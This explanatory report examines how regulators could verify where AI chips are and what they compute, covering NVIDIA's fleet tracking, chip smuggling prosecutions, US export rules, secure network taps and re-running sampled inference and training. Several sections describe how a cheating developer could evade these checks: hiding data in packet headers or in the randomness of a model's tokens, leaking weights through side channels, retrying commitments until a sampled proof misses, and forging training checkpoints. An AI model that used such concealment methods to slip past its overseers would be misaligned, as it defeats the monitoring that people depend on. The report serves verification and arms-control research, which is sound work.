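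NVIDIA's technical description explains that customers can group machines by site, but not how the service locates them. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA times messages between the GPUs and its servers, which locates the GPUs about as accurately as looking up their internet addresses would. Until NVIDIA explains more, outsiders cannot tell whether the service relies on the physical limit on signal speed or on an estimate that a customer could shift.

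On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The aim is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners.

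NVIDIA says the service now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number measures adoption, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that it does not measure how well the service detects diversion. NVIDIA has not given a date for the new requirement or, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, disclosed any penalties for ignoring it. A company could also install the program on some of its servers and sell the rest, so someone has to compare the chips that report with the chips that NVIDIA sold.

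### Going to look

NVIDIA says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, but visits can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the equipment runs. Powering up a chip and having it sign a random number would be a stronger test.

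Another proposal would have BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate, which is too little time to bring smuggled chips back from China unnoticed. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs), so a modest number of requests would add little work. However, embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the scheme needs a central register of chips, which does not yet exist.

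### G42's promise

A buyer can also offer monitoring in return for access to chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

In February 2026 G42 said it intended to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that this was a voluntary pilot using cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes Helberg as promising American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using the clusters improperly. That is a strong promise to base on a framework G42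 had only said it intended to develop. Tracking could help show where the chips are, but assurance against improper use depends on how well G42 checks its customers and on whether anyone independent checks G42.

### What US law requires

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill calls for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time it becomes law, which would include timing checks but might also allow weaker methods.

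The bill is not yet law. Senators included it in their version of the annual defence bill, but the version the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In early December 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the final text, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

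No location check would stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from chips that are lawfully in Malaysia and never leave. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on this loophole with an interim rule, which it released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

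The licensing threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip assumed for the developer's cluster, 750 chips would need about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the draft treaty that Gloria Z used, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A customer below the licensing threshold could therefore break a strict treaty but could hardly train a frontier model.

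Monitoring under this rule is mostly paperwork. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also generally need a licence. US-owned users are exempt if monthly reports list the products, quantities, destinations and parent companies. A data centre that starts serving restricted customers on this scale after delivery also needs authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

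The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law to extend its authority.

### Objections and replies

Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have alleged that NVIDIA's chips and services contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that NVIDIA denies this. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025, NVIDIA insisted that its chips do not have kill switches and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). When it introduced its fleet service, NVIDIA stressed that the software only reads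 data and cannot change how a GPU operates.

Anyone can test that last claim by inspecting the program's published source code. This should ease a cloud company's fear that the program will interfere with its machines, but it cannot resolve the Chinese government's concerns, because the source code does not show what is in the chip or in NVIDIA's cloud.

Surveillance is a more serious objection to fleet reporting than to timing checks. The signed reply in a timing check reveals little beyond a rough distance, but a competitor or government could learn a good deal about a company's business from a continuous record of how busy every chip is. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, describes its purpose narrowly, saying chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. A mechanism built for that purpose would not need temperature or workload readings.

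The industry's technical objection to chip tracking has weakened. Eastland reports that NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100, and NVIDIA now promotes its own software as a way to verify location. This makes it hard to argue that tracking can't be built, though it doesn't prove that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

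Cost is a weak objection to the timing checks themselves. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks, which is small compared with a chip maker's profits. Following up failed checks would cost extra, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology.

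Backers of the bill answer the objections mainly by pointing to smuggling. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) contrasted that statement with prosecutions alleging, among other things, the diversion of $510 million worth of servers. These cases show that paperwork has not been enough to prevent smuggling, but they don't show how many shipments a location check would have caught.

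### Where a chip is and what it does

Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate questions, and their methods become less effective from the first question to the last. They rate timing checks as highly effective for location. To check use, they suggest comparing what a customer declares with its known line of business, which they rate as low in effectiveness, and auditing how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer, which they rate as medium. The audit might show that a customer has enough chips for a large training run, but not whether it carried one out.

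Fleet readings can show that the developer's chips were hot and busy all month, but they give only hints about whether the chips were serving many customers or training a secret model. The location check can't distinguish the two either, because a chip in the declared hall would sign the landmark's random number within the same few milliseconds in both cases.

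## Network taps

A cluster that serves customers sends and receives different data from one that trains a secret model, even though the two can look alike from outside. Serving customers involves a steady flow of prompts in and answers out. A secret training run needs data and instructions from outside, and its owner will eventually want to get the trained weights, or at least the model's answers, out of the building. A network tap on every cable leaving the building would record all of this traffic.

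The developer would keep the traffic and the regulator would receive only hashes of it, so that customers' prompts stay private. The most detailed design of this kind is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues specified for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips. They assume that the chips mainly serve a language model to outside customers.

### One request through the gateway

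Suppose a customer asks the developer's model to summarise a contract. The request crosses the internet encrypted, and a machine at the edge of the developer's site decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits between that machine and the internal network that passes requests to servers, so it handles unencrypted text. A large site would probably need many of these devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

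The request arrives as packets. Each packet has a payload, here a piece of the contract, and a header with the addresses and bookkeeping numbers that the network needs. Senders can choose some of these numbers freely, so they can hide a message in them. For example, a client that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 for each connection can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device therefore replaces the freely chosen numbers with random ones and overwrites any padding with zeros. It keeps a table of the original values so that it can translate the reply into a form that the customer's computer will recognise. Engineers call a device that cleans traffic like this an active warden.

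The device also hashes the payloads but not the headers, because network operators rarely keep headers and nobody can reproduce a hash without the exact original data. Each hash covers an agreed number of packets, whatever they contain, and travels to the regulator over a dedicated fibre. In Cankaya's wider system, the tap sends no timestamps, since the last digits of a precise time could also carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

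The cleaned request goes on to a server, and the summary comes back the same way, usually one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The regulator stores some hashes, and the developer stores the contract, the summary and whatever else crossed the cable.

Some data centres also encrypt traffic inside the building. In that case, the device hashes the encrypted traffic, and the developer has to keep the session keys so that an auditing environment can decrypt the record once the keys are no longer in use.

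A regulator could guess very short payloads from their hashes, as with a bare "yes" or "no". A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a regulator who received one hash per token could hash the whole vocabulary and look up every word of the summary. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time. They consider a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5 × 10^20 in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, a sequence of n tokens has 1,000^n possibilities, and in a month the chip could try them all for sequences of up to about seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets together also removes the problem, and the customer would notice no difference.

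### Splitters and coin flips

The hard part between rival states is agreeing on who builds the taps, because each side would distrust equipment supplied by the other, as with the plutonium detectors. Cankaya's earlier post, *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, describes the taps as a critical point of failure for both parties.

The Secure Gateway Device lets each side use its own processors and monitor the other side's. It uses optical splitters, which send a copy of the light in one fibre into another. The simplest kind is two glass cores fused together. It contains no electronics, so an inspector can check it under a microscope, or swap it for a spare and take it to a laboratory.

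The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them out through a splitter, which gives the prover a copy. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and checks that the two sets match. This confirms that the bits are right, but the verifier's laser could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light. The hashes therefore pass through a relay that the prover controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again as fresh light on a fixed schedule. Because the prover's relay could change the hashes, a second splitter after the relay gives the verifier's processor a copy to compare with what it sent.

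Some links also have to be one-way. Optical isolators pass light in only one direction, which stops the prover from using its monitoring fibre to interfere with the verifier's. For the link that carries challenges into the auditing environment, Cankaya would go further, with only a laser at the sending end, only a detector at the receiving end, and splitters that let the prover check for light travelling the wrong way.

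The random numbers in the headers must be unpredictable, because an outsider who can guess a connection's sequence numbers can hijack it. But if one side chose them, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side has a device that picks a number and sends a commitment to it. The devices reveal their numbers only after both commitments are in, so neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The warden then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them, and each side can check through its own splitter that the warden used the right one.

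The two sides then don't need a processor that they both trust, but they still have to agree that the glass has nothing hidden in it and that the cables run where the plans show. The cross-checks can show that two processors disagree, but not which one is at fault. Cankaya also leaves open how to report such disagreements over an alarm line that a hostile state could not tamper with.

### The manifest

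The hashes alone would be hard to use, because the tap cuts the traffic into slices without regard to where one answer ends and the next begins. Suppose that each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each. The developer's cluster sends a summary of 120 tokens and then a translation of 70. The first hash covers the whole summary and the first 30 tokens of the translation, and the second hash begins with the remaining 40. (In practice the packets of many answers would be mixed together.)

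The manifest records this, so when the regulator challenges the first hash, the developer looks it up and brings both requests and both answers to the auditing environment. The computers there can rebuild the exact stream of 150 packets and hash it again. Without a manifest, the regulator would have to challenge long runs of hashes to be sure of getting at least one complete file.

Cankaya describes two versions of the manifest. The private manifest stays with the developer until a challenge, and may include the tokens and compressed samples of the model's intermediate values. The optional public manifest gives the regulator a label for each range of hashes, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that it can focus its challenges on the kinds of traffic it cares about. The auditing environment checks these labels against the data, so the regulator does not have to trust them.

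Writing a manifest also commits the developer to explaining all the data that left the building, which may be difficult even for an honest developer. Much of the traffic has nothing to do with customers' requests. Engineers log in, servers load files, and scheduling software sends instructions. Cankaya would like all, or almost all, outgoing traffic to follow from recorded activity, but lists whether this is feasible as an open question. If a tenth of honest traffic could not be explained, a cheater could hide forbidden transfers in that unexplained share.

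### Storage, delay and cost

Cankaya and colleagues calculated a deliberately pessimistic upper bound on storage for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They assumed that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and that each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting and is hashed separately. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the prover 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The developer's ten thousand chips would need a tenth of that storage. Hard drives for the prover's traffic would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, excluding backups and electricity, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Simple changes would greatly reduce these amounts. For instance, recording one hash per 100 packets would cut the verifier's share to 2 petabytes.

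Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 chips sends customers less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle. At that rate, the developer's whole cluster would send about 30 gigabits per second. Nobody has published what other traffic crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre, so Cankaya also prices taps for a site of 200,000 chips with a hundred times the estimated traffic. The parts come to $885,000, or about 0.01% of what xAI's similarly equipped Colossus 1 cost to build.

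Re-timing would hold each packet for between 10 and 100 milliseconds. The delay doesn't build up over a long answer, because every token shifts by about the same amount, so a person would hardly notice. A program that made a thousand requests, each waiting for the one before, could take a few minutes longer. A tap failure would do more harm. Cankaya puts the revenue from one 256-chip group at about $100,000 a day, so the taps have to be at least as reliable as the network around them.

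Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. In Frankfurt, Deutsche Börse has 60 devices that tap, timestamp and record exchange traffic, partly to meet rules on evidence. Some of the traders on that network have good reasons to hide what they do. This is decent evidence that taps can capture fast traffic without losing any, but much weaker evidence that they would survive an attack by an intelligence service.

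The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a specification. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran in Python at about 39 megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the rate at which the developer's cluster would send data. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden that keeps up with 100-gigabit links by reprogramming a commercial switch, but they assumed that everyone trusted the switch. A treaty would probably need the same functions on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, which makes it harder for a saboteur at the factory to know what to attack. According to Cankaya, nobody has built such a warden yet. The designers allow a small team a few months to build a demonstration with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. Attackers would then have to spend time trying to defeat it.

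### At the boundary or between the chips

A regulator can also tap the cables inside a data centre. Chips that share a model exchange intermediate results all the time, and in training they also exchange gradients, the calculations that determine how to adjust the weights. Cankaya compares the options roughly as follows:

| Where the tap sits | What crosses it | How much it can record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
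|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Prompts, answers, logins, files | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, weights being loaded or saved | Probably everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Boundary taps work well for inference but poorly for training. During inference, the text that crosses the boundary consists of prompts and responses, and the boundary can enclose as few as several hundred chips. For training, the boundary has to enclose every chip in the run, and the only traffic that crosses it may be a dataset going in and a finished model coming out. Taps on the storage network provide some of the missing information, because they record which data the chips read and when they saved a copy of the weights.

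Taps between chips can record the training as it happens, but the division into hashes and stored data works poorly there because the prover cannot store that much traffic. The prover could try to recompute a challenged sample, but a single differing digit would produce a different hash. Cankaya suggests letting the tap keep the samples themselves, though it would then hold secrets. Alternatively, the prover could log its software and working conditions thoroughly enough to reproduce the sample exactly, which Cankaya calls more speculative.

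Delay matters much more here too, so these taps would have to be passive splitters, with no warden holding up the traffic. A splitter diverts some of the light from the receiver. *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules* (Crook and Carpenter), a paper from the fibre maker Corning, describes how engineers draw up a link budget, which compares the gains and losses along a fibre with the light the receiver needs. Splitting a beam in half uses up a good part of that budget.

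Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has compared tap technologies for verification by their effect on link budgets, reliability and delay. According to Cankaya, it is not yet known whether passive splitting works under realistic conditions on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols a second, and Amodo is working on the question. The answer will decide whether taps between chips can be installed quickly and at scale, or whether a verifier has to rely on monitoring at the boundary. If the light is too weak after the split, each tap needs an amplifier or has to receive and resend the signal. For multimode fibre, a cheaper kind common on short links, no suitable amplifier exists, and operators would have to replace the transceivers at the ends. Progress has been slow, and in a status report relayed in the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, Amodo rated only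 four of 17 strands of engineering work on taps and re-execution as active.

Chips inside a rack usually communicate over copper cables, which are harder to tap because they can't be split passively. The maker of the switches or signal repeaters would have to add an outlet, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The groups of chips behind such connections are also growing. Google's can exceed 9,000 chips, nearly as many as the developer's whole cluster, and an entire frontier training run could finish inside one group without its traffic crossing a tap between groups.

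Chip security features can also make tapped data unreadable. NVIDIA's confidential mode now encrypts the links between its chips, so a tap there would record encrypted data. If the keys never leave the protected hardware, even an honest operator could not decrypt it for an inspector.

A simpler measure is to limit the speed of the cables instead of recording their traffic. If small groups of chips have fast links inside the group and only slow links to other groups, training a large model across the groups becomes impractical, but each group can still serve customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, where Cankaya works, reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype limiter for trays of chips. This measure would suit an agreement that bans large training runs outright, but it would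 not show a regulator which model the developer served or what people used it for.

### What can still get out

A tap is useful only if no data leaves by another route, so the design assumes a guarded building with no hidden cables or transmitters. Even then, computers give off radio waves, heat and sound, and draw power from a line that runs outside. Any of these could in principle be a side channel that carries data past the tap.

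The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits a side channel's data rate to B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Enclosures reduce S, and deliberately added noise increases N. Cankaya proposes adding sensors that belong to the verifier and can send it only an alarm. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, such defences could limit the leak to around kilobits per second for each rack or group of racks, and the cost of the parts is not the obstacle. The leak rate is an estimate, and no one has measured it at a working site.

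At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. But the same channel could carry about 10 MB of text a day, more than anyone could read in that time. Defences that limit leaks to this rate would keep stolen or secretly trained weights in the building, but would not stop a hidden model from sending out its answers.

A much larger leak runs through the tapped cable itself. Language models generate words partly at random, and a cheating developer could use that randomness to hide data in answers that look ordinary. Re-execution catches most but not all of this data, because repeated runs on AI chips can differ slightly and the check has to allow for that. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would still get through. For 200,000 chips that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.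 The developer's ten thousand chips would need about a month and a half. These rates assume the worst case, in which every chip is busy serving answers and the cheater controls them all, but they exceed every other leak in the design by orders of magnitude. In the separate study of tap placement, Cankaya gives a rough figure of 100 bits per second for a well-defended boundary and calls the true rate the most important unknown. That figure is believable only if developers first make inference exactly repeatable.

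Traffic into the building is even less controlled. The device cleans the headers of incoming packets, but customers can write anything in a prompt, so someone could use prompts to send instructions to a hidden program.

Even a perfect tap would only catch results as they leave the hall. A secret experiment might end in a single yes or no, and Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every last bit. A state could also train a forbidden model, store the weights on disks inside the hall and start using them there on the day it abandons the agreement, without ever sending them past the tap. For such hidden work, the designers look to other checks, such as taps between the chips and an account of how much computing the chips actually did.

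## Re-running samples of training and model use

The hashes from a network tap stop the developer from changing its records later, but they don't show that the approved model produced the answers. To establish that, the regulator needs to have a random sample re-run.

Suppose the developer's cluster answered ten million requests last month, and the regulator holds a commitment to the record of each one. Each record contains the prompt, the answer, the hash of the weights, and the settings and random seed used to choose words. The regulator draws 300 record numbers at random, and the developer produces those records. If their hashes match the commitments, a machine in the auditing environment reruns each prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.

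Let p be the share of records that are false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n draws all miss the false records is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction p of the records is false, the regulator needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance of finding one, whatever the total number of records.

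The checks themselves take little compute. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Repeating them takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one of the developer's chips could do in under three hours.

### When the formula holds

The developer must not be able to predict or influence the selection of samples. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) built a system that commits to the intermediate results of a model run and then proves only randomly selected parts of the run. To avoid waiting for a verifier, such systems often compute the selection from the prover's own commitments. A cheating prover can then commit, see which parts would be checked, change something and try again until the check misses the false part. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019,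 one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With a 95% chance of detection per attempt, a cheater would need 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second in total.

Lim and Yong's remedy is to accept exactly one commitment per request and only then draw the sample. The draw uses a random number from the verifier or from a public source the parties named in advance. The developer could still refuse to answer after seeing an unfavorable draw, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a failure.

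The sampled requests also have to be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64, because chips process many requests together. If a cheater falsifies whole batches, the sample amounts to 50 independent draws, and the verifier's chance of detecting a 0.1% falsification rate falls from 96% to about 5%. The verifier should spread its sample over as many batches as it can.

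If re-running a false record exposes it only half the time, the regulator needs twice as many checks. The formula is also useful only against fairly widespread cheating. If one record in ten million is false, 300 checks have a 0.003% chance of finding it. Lim and Yong faced the same problem when checking a single answer. They divided a run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 parts, always proved the first and last, and drew three of the other 161 to prove as well. If one of those 161 was false, it had a 1.9% chance of being drawn, and it would take 160 separate audits of the same fault to reach a 95% chance of catching it.

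When the regulator samples records, it should weight them by chip time, because some records represent far more computing than others. A secret training job might appear in the manifest as a single long batch job among millions of short requests.

The formula also doesn't account for unrecorded work. If the developer truthfully records every request but trains a model on 500 other chips without recording the training, p is zero and no number of checks will find it.

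### Why identical runs differ

Comparing two results is difficult because chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

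A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests it is handling at once, which changes with customer demand. Different splits can give slightly different results. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always took the top-scoring token.

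Rounding differences would thus make an honest developer fail a comparison that requires an exact match, and could give a dishonest developer an excuse for every mismatch. Verification can either allow for this noise or rely on records detailed enough to reproduce each run exactly.

### Allowing for the noise

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, takes the first approach. To choose each token, language model software usually adds random noise to every candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, which leaves almost no freedom in which token is picked.

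The verifier's machine feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which handles tokens three to five times as fast as writing a new answer. At each position, it works out which token it would have picked. If that token matches the recorded one, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the total for its own choice and the total for the recorded token. The gap is small when rounding has tipped a near-tie the other way, and tends to be larger when the model is wrong. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above the range for honest runs.

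Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using NVIDIA's A100 and H200 chips and about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test needed about 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when the provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider does no extra work because the text itself is the evidence.

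The method was weakest when the verifier accepted several setups as legitimate. When the 30-billion-weight model could run on either A100s or H200s, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting or a rare fault in the choice of tokens. Using the same hardware on both sides fixed this, and so did scores that gave more weight to rare large gaps. One legitimate software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit violation did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results. How much difference to accept as noise is partly a choice, and two rival states would have to negotiate it.

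A 1% false-alarm rate is also a problem for the sampling formula. If the regulator makes 3,000 checks to look for a 0.1% rate of false records, it should expect about three false records in its sample and about 30 false alarms from accurate ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more text per check.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's intermediate values and detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. The provider has to save these samples, which take up less than half a byte per token on matching hardware and up to 30 bytes in the hardest case. An earlier method of this kind, *TOPLOC*, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Its developers report no errors in their own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found its fixed threshold too coarse to detect compression. Neither method can show that the model wrote the text, because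 a provider could make up an answer, run the right model over it and save valid samples.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya argues that most of the noise is not random at all. In experiments with unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, repeated runs agreed to the last bit whenever five things were the same:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the form in which the chips used them;
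- the way the software divided the model among chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, so the developer only has to log one extra whole number per step. In one test, ten runs on each of seven GPU products gave identical results within each product. Results from H100s and H200s also matched each other, but not those from A100s.

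The exceptions came from routines that add up partial sums in whatever order the chip finishes them. Cankaya found these exceptions only with some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, including Kimi K2 Thinking. Switching to a different routine solved the problem for one affected Qwen model.

A state that distrusts its rival's chips may not want to use them for checking, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's rounding on ordinary processors. In one block of a small Qwen model, at 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also matched the complete model on short inputs on an A100. On an H100 with 100-token inputs, 37.9% of the values in one step were wrong because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary routine. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Cankaya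 says these make up most of the frontier. Counting only the raw arithmetic, three large server processors could re-run the 3,200 requests in a day, but imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many processors.

Exact replay removes the margin of error in which a cheater could hide data, including model weights being smuggled out. It can also expose some hidden work. For example, if the developer logs a batch of eight requests but secretly adds a ninth, the last digits of the numerical outputs for the other eight usually change.

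Batch size doesn't always affect the results, though. It had no effect when the chips were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical output when the chips were generating answers. A hidden request would leave no trace in those cases. Replaying an A100's work on an H100 could not reveal the batch size at all, because the difference between the chips was larger than the effect of batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose results do depend on batch size. Developers have reasons to prefer routines that are unaffected by it, since these make debugging easier. An early version of such routines reduced throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports negligible overhead from its own when its model is generating answers.

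A setting labelled "deterministic" may not be enough for an exact match. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and another program, SGLang, on an H200. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every test. One version of SGLang's mode matched only 3 of 384 pairs in a test that compared reading a text in one pass with writing it token by token. This is the comparison a verifier would most like to make. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more things to record, including driver versions, the order of requests and the state of the cache, and warns that even a complete list does not guarantee an exact match.

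A regulator that suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model could start using the statistical test now, at least for open models. For a closed model, someone has to load the weights onto the machine that runs the check. Rival states have a stronger reason to insist on exact replay, because a cheating state would exploit any tolerance they agreed on.

### Repeating pieces of a training run

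Training takes weeks and produces a single set of weights, so it doesn't leave millions of short records to sample. The usual solution is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the training software's internal state, at regular intervals. In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method that uses checkpoints to settle who trained a model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the idea to regulation. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights they held, and the developer would keep a training transcript explaining how those weights were produced.

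The transcript contains the checkpoints, hashes of the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings and the random seeds. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the second.

Each check takes far more compute than it does for inference. Suppose the developer used the 10^25 FLOP that its ten thousand chips could perform in a month for one training run, divided into 1,000 segments. Repeating one segment would take 100 chips about three days. If ten segments were false, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 segments, a quarter of the run, for a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This is slightly fewer than the formula gives because the verifier would not draw the same segment twice. Shorter segments take less compute to check but need more storage, and for a model with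 405 billion weights, a copy of the weights alone takes up 810 gigabytes.

Early versions of the method let the repeated checkpoint differ slightly from the saved one, to allow for rounding. Other researchers then showed how to forge a transcript without carrying out the training it describes. A forger starts with a finished model, which may be stolen or trained on forbidden data, and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it. If the invented checkpoints are close enough together, or if the forger doctors the data to push the weights in the right direction, every segment falls within the tolerance.

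To make forgery harder, the verifier can supply the random number from which the developer generates the starting weights, require the developer to commit to the data and its order before training begins, and collect a hash of each checkpoint during the run. A forger then can't work backwards from the final weights. Exact replay would also remove the tolerance for small numerical differences, but Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and training uses more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Some leading developers already prefer replacements for these routines because they make training more stable.

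Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The slowdown is larger when individual layers are split across chips, because today's repeatable modes reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89%.

### Proofs that nobody has to re-run

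Replay needs a machine that both sides trust with the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this need, because the developer's computer would produce a file that anyone can check without seeing the weights.

For inference, the developer proves, roughly, that it knows weights matching a published commitment and that the agreed program, given those weights and a specific prompt, produces a specific answer. The checker sees the commitment, the prompt and the answer, but not the weights or any intermediate values.

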